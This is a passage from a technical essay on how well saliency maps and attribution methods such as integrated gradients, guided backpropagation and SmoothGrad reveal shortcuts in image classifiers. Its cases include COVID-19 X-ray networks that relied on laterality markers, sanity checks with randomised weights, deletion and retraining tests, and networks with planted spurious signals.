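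The evidence is better for CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP was developed. In BiLRP maps, CLIP appeared to match pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. The researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight types of truck. A second test used 16 types of fish. The maps for all three foundation models highlighted people instead of fish, so the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an ordinary model trained on labels for comparison.

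| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost more than a point when the logo was added, as the maps had suggested. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP scored 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% with the logo. The fish result is less clear, because the researchers selected pictures instead of editing them. The model trained with labels also lost two points, so pictures with people may be harder to classify. That explains BarlowTwins' loss of 7.5 points less well.

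Their last case was a factory inspection model, which flags a product when its photograph differs too much from photographs of products without defects. The heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance on the background. An ordinary heat map shows where the relevance is but not what kind of pattern produced it, so the researchers also divided the relevance between coarse and fine detail. Much of the relevance on the background came from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

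They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms (1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With a blur added at the input, the model scored 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one.

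## Integrated gradients and the COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and concluded that most of the networks' accuracy came from shortcuts.

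In the usual training data, X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from one source and X-rays of people without it came from another, so a classifier could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. The first dataset that DeGrave and colleagues used had 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, all of people without COVID-19, and 408 from a GitHub collection gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them of people with COVID-19. Their second dataset came entirely from the region around Valencia in Spain, so it seemed less prone to this problem. It had 96,270 X-rays of people without COVID-19 from one hospital and 1,596 of people with it from several hospitals.

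They trained five networks on each dataset. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and GitHub | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

When moved to other hospitals, the first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second group lost even more. One likely reason is the direction of the X-ray beam. In the Valencia data, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the COVID-19 X-rays but only 4.7% of the others. A rule that used only beam direction, labelling every such X-ray "COVID-19", would score about 0.77 on that dataset. In the other dataset, these X-rays were more common at the US hospital (40%) than in the GitHub collection (26%), so the rule would probably do worse than guessing.

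A drop in accuracy can have other causes. For example, X-rays in publications may show unusually clear cases. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some people who test positive have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. Networks trained with these labels scored 0.973 on new Valencia X-rays but still only 0.74 on the other dataset. Simpler models had a similar gap. Shortcuts were now the best explanation, but nobody knew which ones the networks were using.

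### How integrated gradients works

To find them, the researchers made saliency maps with a variant of integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. Integrated gradients starts at a baseline x′ and moves to the input x in a straight line, so that all the features change together. It averages each feature's gradient along the line, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

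IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the earlier example of f(x) = min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 when x is below 1 and 0 when x is above 1, so its average along the path is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives a score of 1, although the gradient at the input is 0.

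That score equals f(2) − f(0), which is 1. With any number of features, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by taking gradients at evenly spaced points, and completeness can be used to check the result. For min(x, 1), five points give 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

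Integrated gradients uses only the gradients of the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same scores. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give two such networks different scores.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. For example, suppose a model computes min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight path x₁ is always smaller, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. A path that raised x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 3 would reverse the scores, because the output would change only while x₂ was rising. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't make the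 straight path a better account of what the network computes, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to the straight path.

### Black baselines and dark pixels

The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline always scores 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal. Black pixels likewise score 0 when the baseline is a black image.

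Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model computes

score = left + 2 × (1 − right).

If the left pixel is white and the right one black, the score is 3. Blackening the left pixel lowers it to 2, and whitening the right pixel lowers it to 1, so the dark pixel matters more. Integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Baseline (left, right) | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
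|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image A (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Image B (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the black baseline, the dark pixel gets zero attribution, and checking completeness doesn't reveal the error because the attributions still add up to the correct total. Averaging over images A and B restores the correct order.

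This averaging is the idea behind expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced. The method repeatedly draws a baseline from a set of images and a random point on the line from it to the input, then averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

With expected gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baselines. The method outperformed integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures in a benchmark on synthetic data, though mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. It also needs more samples before the scores settle.

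Expected gradients has passed at least one test with a known answer. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the top left corner encoded the right answer. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied on it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced maps that looked more plausible because they traced the digits.

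### What the maps highlighted

DeGrave and colleagues used training X-rays from people without COVID-19 as baselines. Each map therefore concerns the difference between the classifier's output for one X-ray and its average output for those baselines.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. Others highlighted arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images, or the image edges, the heart's outline and the diaphragm. In the map for one COVID-19 patient's X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

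The researchers checked the maps on 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative. They replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest scores with the corresponding pixels from an average COVID-19 X-ray. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. This is a weak test, though, because a method that simply picked out text and sharp edges might also have done better than random selection.

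The highlighted edges and corners also call for caution because *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that expected gradients gives too much weight to the background of images. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline, so a region that looks unusual can get a high score even if the network is only mildly sensitive to it. The researchers who studied the X-ray classifiers got similar maps for several X-rays when they took baselines from the other dataset, so the highlighting is less likely to be an artifact of the baseline. But they had no network known to be free of shortcuts to test the method on, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

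### Generated images and direct edits

Next, without relying on saliency maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generative model to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 source, and another to do the reverse. Two other networks were trained to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones, which pushed the generative models to change whatever distinguished the sources. Each altered X-ray also had to turn back into the original when the other generative model processed it, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

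The generative models made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The marker and border changes revealed shortcuts available in the data, whether or not the classifiers had learned them. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so they must have used something that had changed. But the lungs, markers and borders had changed together, so the result did not show which of them the classifiers used.

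To test how these features affected the classifier's output, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays directly. They swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, because the maps had highlighted shoulders there in positive X-rays. They report the outputs as log odds, and the table also gives the corresponding probabilities of COVID-19.

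| X-ray and edit | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19, marker swapped | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Without COVID-19, marker swapped | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% |
| Without COVID-19, shoulders moved | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% |

As a control, they made each kind of edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, no random patch had a larger effect than the first edit, and four had a larger effect in each of the other two cases. Pasting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effects. In the second edit, a few letters raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to nearly one in two.

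However, none of the three edits would have changed the diagnosis at a cut-off of 50%. Results from single X-rays also don't show how much of the overall accuracy depended on markers. Swapping markers throughout a test set and measuring the AUROC again would have come closer to showing this. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Their experiments make this plausible, but they didn't measure the share directly.

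### Which evidence was enough

The drop in accuracy was reason enough not to use these classifiers in other hospitals, and a tester could have found it without any explanation method. But it did not show the cause, and good accuracy elsewhere would not have ruled out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained further networks to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and all of them scored above 0.94 on the other dataset. For example, if COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and remain accurate at both.

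The marker swap was enough to show that the classifier responded to markers in those X-rays. The maps and generated images could not have shown this alone, but they helped identify what to edit. The researchers could have chosen the markers without them, because earlier work had found that pneumonia classifiers could exploit text on X-rays, and the researchers' average image of each source plainly shows the differences in markers. The maps were more useful in the shoulder experiment, where the researchers formed their hypothesis by comparing maps of X-rays with and without the disease.

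Some shortcuts have no location for a heat map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers designed to detect one kind of shortcut each. If such a classifier can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A network that relied on contrast could produce a reassuring map with bright lungs.

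### Newer baselines and paths

Researchers have recently tried to make the maps more reliable. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a counterfactual baseline, a version of the patient's own image without the disease. It proves that if the two images differ only in the diseased area, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only to that area. This baseline may help a doctor locate the disease, but it would be a bad choice for finding shortcuts. A laterality marker would be identical in both images and score 0, however heavily the network relied on it.

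*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) instead draws baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input. With evenly spread draws, this cuts the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third, but it also shrinks the scores. For the function min(x, 1), x would get 0.25 instead of 1, because half of the sampled baselines lie where the function is flat.

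Other researchers change the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a curve that depends on the model, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several methods designed to keep the intermediate images realistic. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), Murphy and Shrestha use a function with a single bump to demonstrate the problem. They moved the bump around a circle, always far from the input, and the integrated gradients scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight path. Their method, which averages the model's output over many noisy versions of the input and gradually reduces the noise, weakened this effect but did not remove it.

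On 1,000 photographs and two networks, their method came first or second on every measure they report. One of those measures gives higher scores to maps that highlight the object in the photograph, so a faithful map of a classifier that relied on a marker outside the lungs would score lower. Better paths and baselines could change which parts of the X-rays the maps highlight, but the accuracy drop and the marker swap don't depend on paths or baselines, so the criticism of the COVID-19 classifiers still holds.

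## Saliency maps computed on networks with random weights

DeGrave and colleagues could not test their maps on a network known to be free of shortcuts because they did not have one. A network with random weights has no shortcuts, since it has learned nothing. If a saliency method produces the same map for that network as for a trained one, the map isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and two popular methods failed them.

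### From gradients to maps

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient. For deep networks, these maps often look like scattered specks, because the gradient varies almost randomly from pixel to pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposes averaging the specks away. The method makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map E for every copy and takes the average:

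SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ).

Here gᵢ is the noise added to copy i. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) puts the usual standard deviation of the noise at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The gradient of the earlier function min(x, 1) is 0 at x = 1.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 31% of the copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.31.

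Backpropagation computes a gradient one layer at a time, starting from the output. At each ReLU unit, it passes the signal back if the unit was active and blocks it if the unit's output was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal at these units.

In the earlier network, tag = 1 and horse = 2, with A = 3 × tag + 0.5 × horse and B = −1 × tag + 1.5 × horse. If the score is instead 3A − B, the gradient is 10 for the tag and 0 for the horse, because the horse's effects through A and B cancel out. The signal reaching B is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives 9 for the tag and 1.5 for the horse. The horse seems to matter, although a small change to it would leave the score the same. On photographs, the method produces clean, sharp outlines that look much better than plain gradients.

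Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the cells of each feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and turns negative totals into zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Aᵏ is feature map k and αₖ is its weight. For example, if a map that responds to ears has the value 4 in some cell and a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that cell of the sum. The grid often has only a few dozen cells, so the result looks like a soft blob when stretched over the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

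### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the parameter test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working from the output layer towards the input, and computed new maps after each step. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using the signs of the scores and one ignoring them. If the scores of three pixels change from 5, −4 and 1 to −5, 4 and 1, the correlation is −1 with signs and 1 without them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two maps patch by patch, and the fourth measure compares the directions of their edges. All four are close to 0 when one of the maps is random noise.

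Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the researchers randomized the weights. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network, even when every weight was random. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The trained network and a completely random one produced almost indistinguishable maps. Guided backpropagation would therefore have given almost the same map if the network had learned nothing, even though a map that traces the bones looks sensible for this task.

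In integrated gradients maps of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps' rank correlation with the originals stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies the gradients by the image's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless, and a person looking at the map could easily miss the change.

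For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They trained networks on this data until the networks predicted over 95% of the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Their guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

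The methods that failed behave much like an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network with one convolutional layer. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the units around it are active. Where brightness is uniform, these units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, whether the filter's weights are trained or random.

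A method that fails the parameter test cannot help a tester find out what a network has learned. Its maps may still highlight the right pixels, because the object in a photograph often contains most of the edges and is also what the network uses. Passing proves much less than failing, because a program that ignored the network and drew new random specks each time would pass easily. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Telling a faulty network from a sound one is also harder than telling a trained network from a random one, and researchers have since tried guided backpropagation on networks with planted faults.

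### Objections to the parameter test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights it. A random network may also respond to the digit, so similar maps for the two networks do not show that the method ignores the network.

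They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, while its maps for random networks highlighted both objects.

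This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The result is less helpful for testing with ordinary photographs, because each usually has one main object, so the map may look the same for any network. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

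Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how researchers measure the change. The formula for SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is then about 0.005, close to the best possible score. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so they start with an advantage. This might also explain an oddity in the 2018 results. By SSIM, Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did about as badly on Inception v3 as the two methods that failed.

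Their other objection is that a network with random upper layers is only partly random. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the whole network can't either, and a faithful map should leave the patch dark before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the layer above them gets random weights. By their theorem, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of raising the total of a unit in that layer by more than the active group does.

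Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores stayed close to the originals. A faithful map should then change little too, but it would score poorly on the randomisation test for that reason. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods.

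Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises the lowest layers first. Gradient methods did worse as a result, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

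Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, calculates the entropy ξ (a measure of how evenly the scores fill the bins) and reports

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before.

If the scores fill two bins equally before randomisation and four bins equally afterwards, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are, so if the high scores moved from the dog to the sky and the overall distribution of scores stayed the same, the result would be 0. Randomly generated maps, which should always come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

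Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed similar under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the repaired tests did best in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, and no test scored above 0.74. Every saliency method they tried, including guided backpropagation, responded to the weights to some degree, so all of them passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

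### Deleting and inserting pixels

Other researchers evaluate maps by changing the image instead of the network. In a deletion test, they paint over the pixels with the highest scores, a few at a time, and record how the output falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the highest-scored pixels first. The same tests work for text, with words in place of pixels.

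Suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, all equal to 1, and the network computes 5a + 3b + c. Deleting the pixels from most to least important gives outputs of 9, 4, 1 and 0, which average 3.5. The reverse order gives 9, 8, 5 and 0, which average 5.5. A lower average is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on three networks, replacing image patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both in the parameter test.

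The two tests disagree because a deletion test checks whether a map ranks one image's pixels correctly for one trained network, while the parameter test checks whether the map would be different for another network. An edge detector can do well at deletion if the network happens to rely on edges, but it always fails the parameter test. Random specks pass the parameter test but do no better than guessing at deletion. A tester looking for a shortcut needs a map that does well on both, because the map has to find the right pixels and look different when the network doesn't use the shortcut.

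Deletion has the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised, since a photograph full of painted-over pixels is an off-distribution input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

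### Retraining after deletion

They therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. In a small check with 16 features, of which only 4 were useful, they tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone.

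Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to 18 ways of scoring pixels on three large sets of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than picking pixels at random, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance instead of their average.

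These results are less damaging than they look, because ROAR tests a new network, not the one the map explains. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, networks that never saw the watermark did almost as well as those that learned to use it. If a map correctly picked out the watermark and ROAR removed it, the retrained network would use the animals instead, and its score would barely drop. ROAR would therefore rate the map poorly even though it had found the shortcut. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network is different and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, adds that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of any particular input.

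The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class. If a map highlights the watermark, which appears in most dog pictures and few cat pictures, painting over it leaves a patch of the same shape in the same pictures. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network could use the positions of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the pattern of deleted pixels alone carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. Its alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps in a way designed to hide their shape.

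ROAR also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of each bird photograph in a dataset, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 62% accuracy when scattered pixels were deleted, but only 5% when one solid rectangle was deleted, because scattered pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours than a whole missing bird.

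They then blurred the maps from several saliency methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR grade in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD grade in 78 of 81. Differences in blurriness explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. This casts doubt on the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that they removed whole objects where other methods removed scattered pixels. Blurriness may also have helped Grad-CAM. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was among the best methods under ROAR, and another method caught up with it after smoothing.

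Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random results and attributed them to negative scores. For example, if cats and dogs both have pointed ears but cats have them more often, the ears count towards "cat" and against "dog". ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the ears from pictures of cats and leaves them on dogs, which makes pointed ears a reliable sign of a dog in the altered pictures.

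Cai and colleagues' solution is to keep the highest-scored pixels, delete the rest and briefly retrain only the network's final layer. Integrated gradients then did best on three small datasets, as they had expected from theory. They take this as a sign that the new test works, which is somewhat circular, because the test was supposed to check whether integrated gradients is as good as the theory predicts. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-scored pixels, but with full retraining, and found that this hardly distinguished between the methods.

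On a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network, integrated gradients did no better than random even in the new test. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path the method follows from baseline to input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 0 all along the path, so both features score 0. But setting just one of them to 0 raises the output to 1.

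### Recent uses of the tests

Deletion without retraining remains common, and its results depend on what replaces the pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared over 15 saliency methods on more than 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with black, noise, average colours or shuffled pixels. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose one pixel has coefficient 3 and value 0.1, and another has coefficient 1 and value 0.9. Blackening them changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes it by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Black therefore favours integrated gradients, and added noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

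Insertion rankings were much steadier, but this was because insertion earned 80% of its score while the images were still far from anything in the training data, as Picard and colleagues found. None of the existing replacements they tried removed information well without also making the images strange. Researchers are still looking for better ones. For example, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input after deletion and uses random deletions of the same size as a control.

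The parameter test is also still in use, usually as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the highest-scoring tenths of the maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance.

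*FedXCrop* (2026) used the parameter test on a network that detects crop diseases in photographs. The table shows the rank correlation between the original maps and those made after randomising the network's weights, averaged over 40 images.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
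| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map comes from simple image structure rather than what the classifier learned. The last two rows suggest a milder reading. SmoothGrad's maps did change once the earlier blocks were random, and Binder and colleagues would expect some similarity while those blocks kept their trained weights. On this evidence, SmoothGrad depends on the learned weights, but its maps are a poor guide to how the final layers use the features they receive.

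Some researchers now design methods to do well on the tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps for insertion and deletion, although it also checks how the results vary with different ways of altering the image. A map tuned this way may show the pixels that the network relies on, or just the alterations that most disrupt its output. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the measures as too unreliable for comparing saliency methods with one another. Its own tests, on networks that detect AI-generated images, gave a negative result, but it cites work on ordinary object recognition in which several methods did beat a random map. A tester can compare a method with random maps and an edge detector as controls, on the network in question, without settling which method is best in general.

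## X-ray classifiers with planted faults, and whether people could find them

Comparing saliency maps with random maps and edge detectors can show that a method is useless, but not that it finds faults. To measure whether methods find faults, Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on their networks with planted faults and on sound ones. They then asked 200 people to judge faulty and sound classifiers.

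### Planting a fault

The networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, graded X-rays of knees for arthritis, and classified photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a fault, the researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, the altered class was "pre-puberty".

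A network may not learn to use a signal just because the training data contains it. The researchers therefore measured how often adding the signal switched a prediction to the altered class, j:

spurious score = P(prediction is j with the signal | prediction was not j without it).

For example, if adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changes 90 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This is a behavioural test, so it doesn't depend on the explanations they wanted to evaluate. But the thresholds exclude networks that rely moderately on a signal, whose faults are probably harder to find.

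### Measuring the maps

The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps by SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure from the random-weights test, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

- The known-fault measure (K-SSD) compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. It should be high.
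- One false-alarm measure (FAM-GT) compares a sound network's map of such an image with the same ideal map. It should be low.
- Another false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of an image containing the signal. It should also be low.
- The unknown-fault measure, which they call the cause-for-concern measure (CCM), compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. If it is high, the maps are unlikely to warn a tester who has only such images.

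The table gives the averages for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault (K-SSD) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm (FAM-GT) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm (FAM) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown fault (CCM) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in faulty networks, and guided backpropagation did so best, although it had failed the random-weights test. But the maps of sound networks also resembled the ideal map, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, gradient maps scored higher for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). So a tester who saw a bright tag could not safely conclude that the network relied on it.

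These figures are average similarities, so they don't show how many sound networks a tester would wrongly reject. Some of the similarity may also come from areas that are dark in every map, such as the black background of a hand X-ray.

The blur was much harder to detect. The known-fault measure was between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and no higher than 0.35 on the other images, but an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays under an undefined label, "SISM-GT". This appears to be the same comparison, in which case the two tables conflict. The paper's text is consistent with the lower figures.

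### Would anything have alerted the tester?

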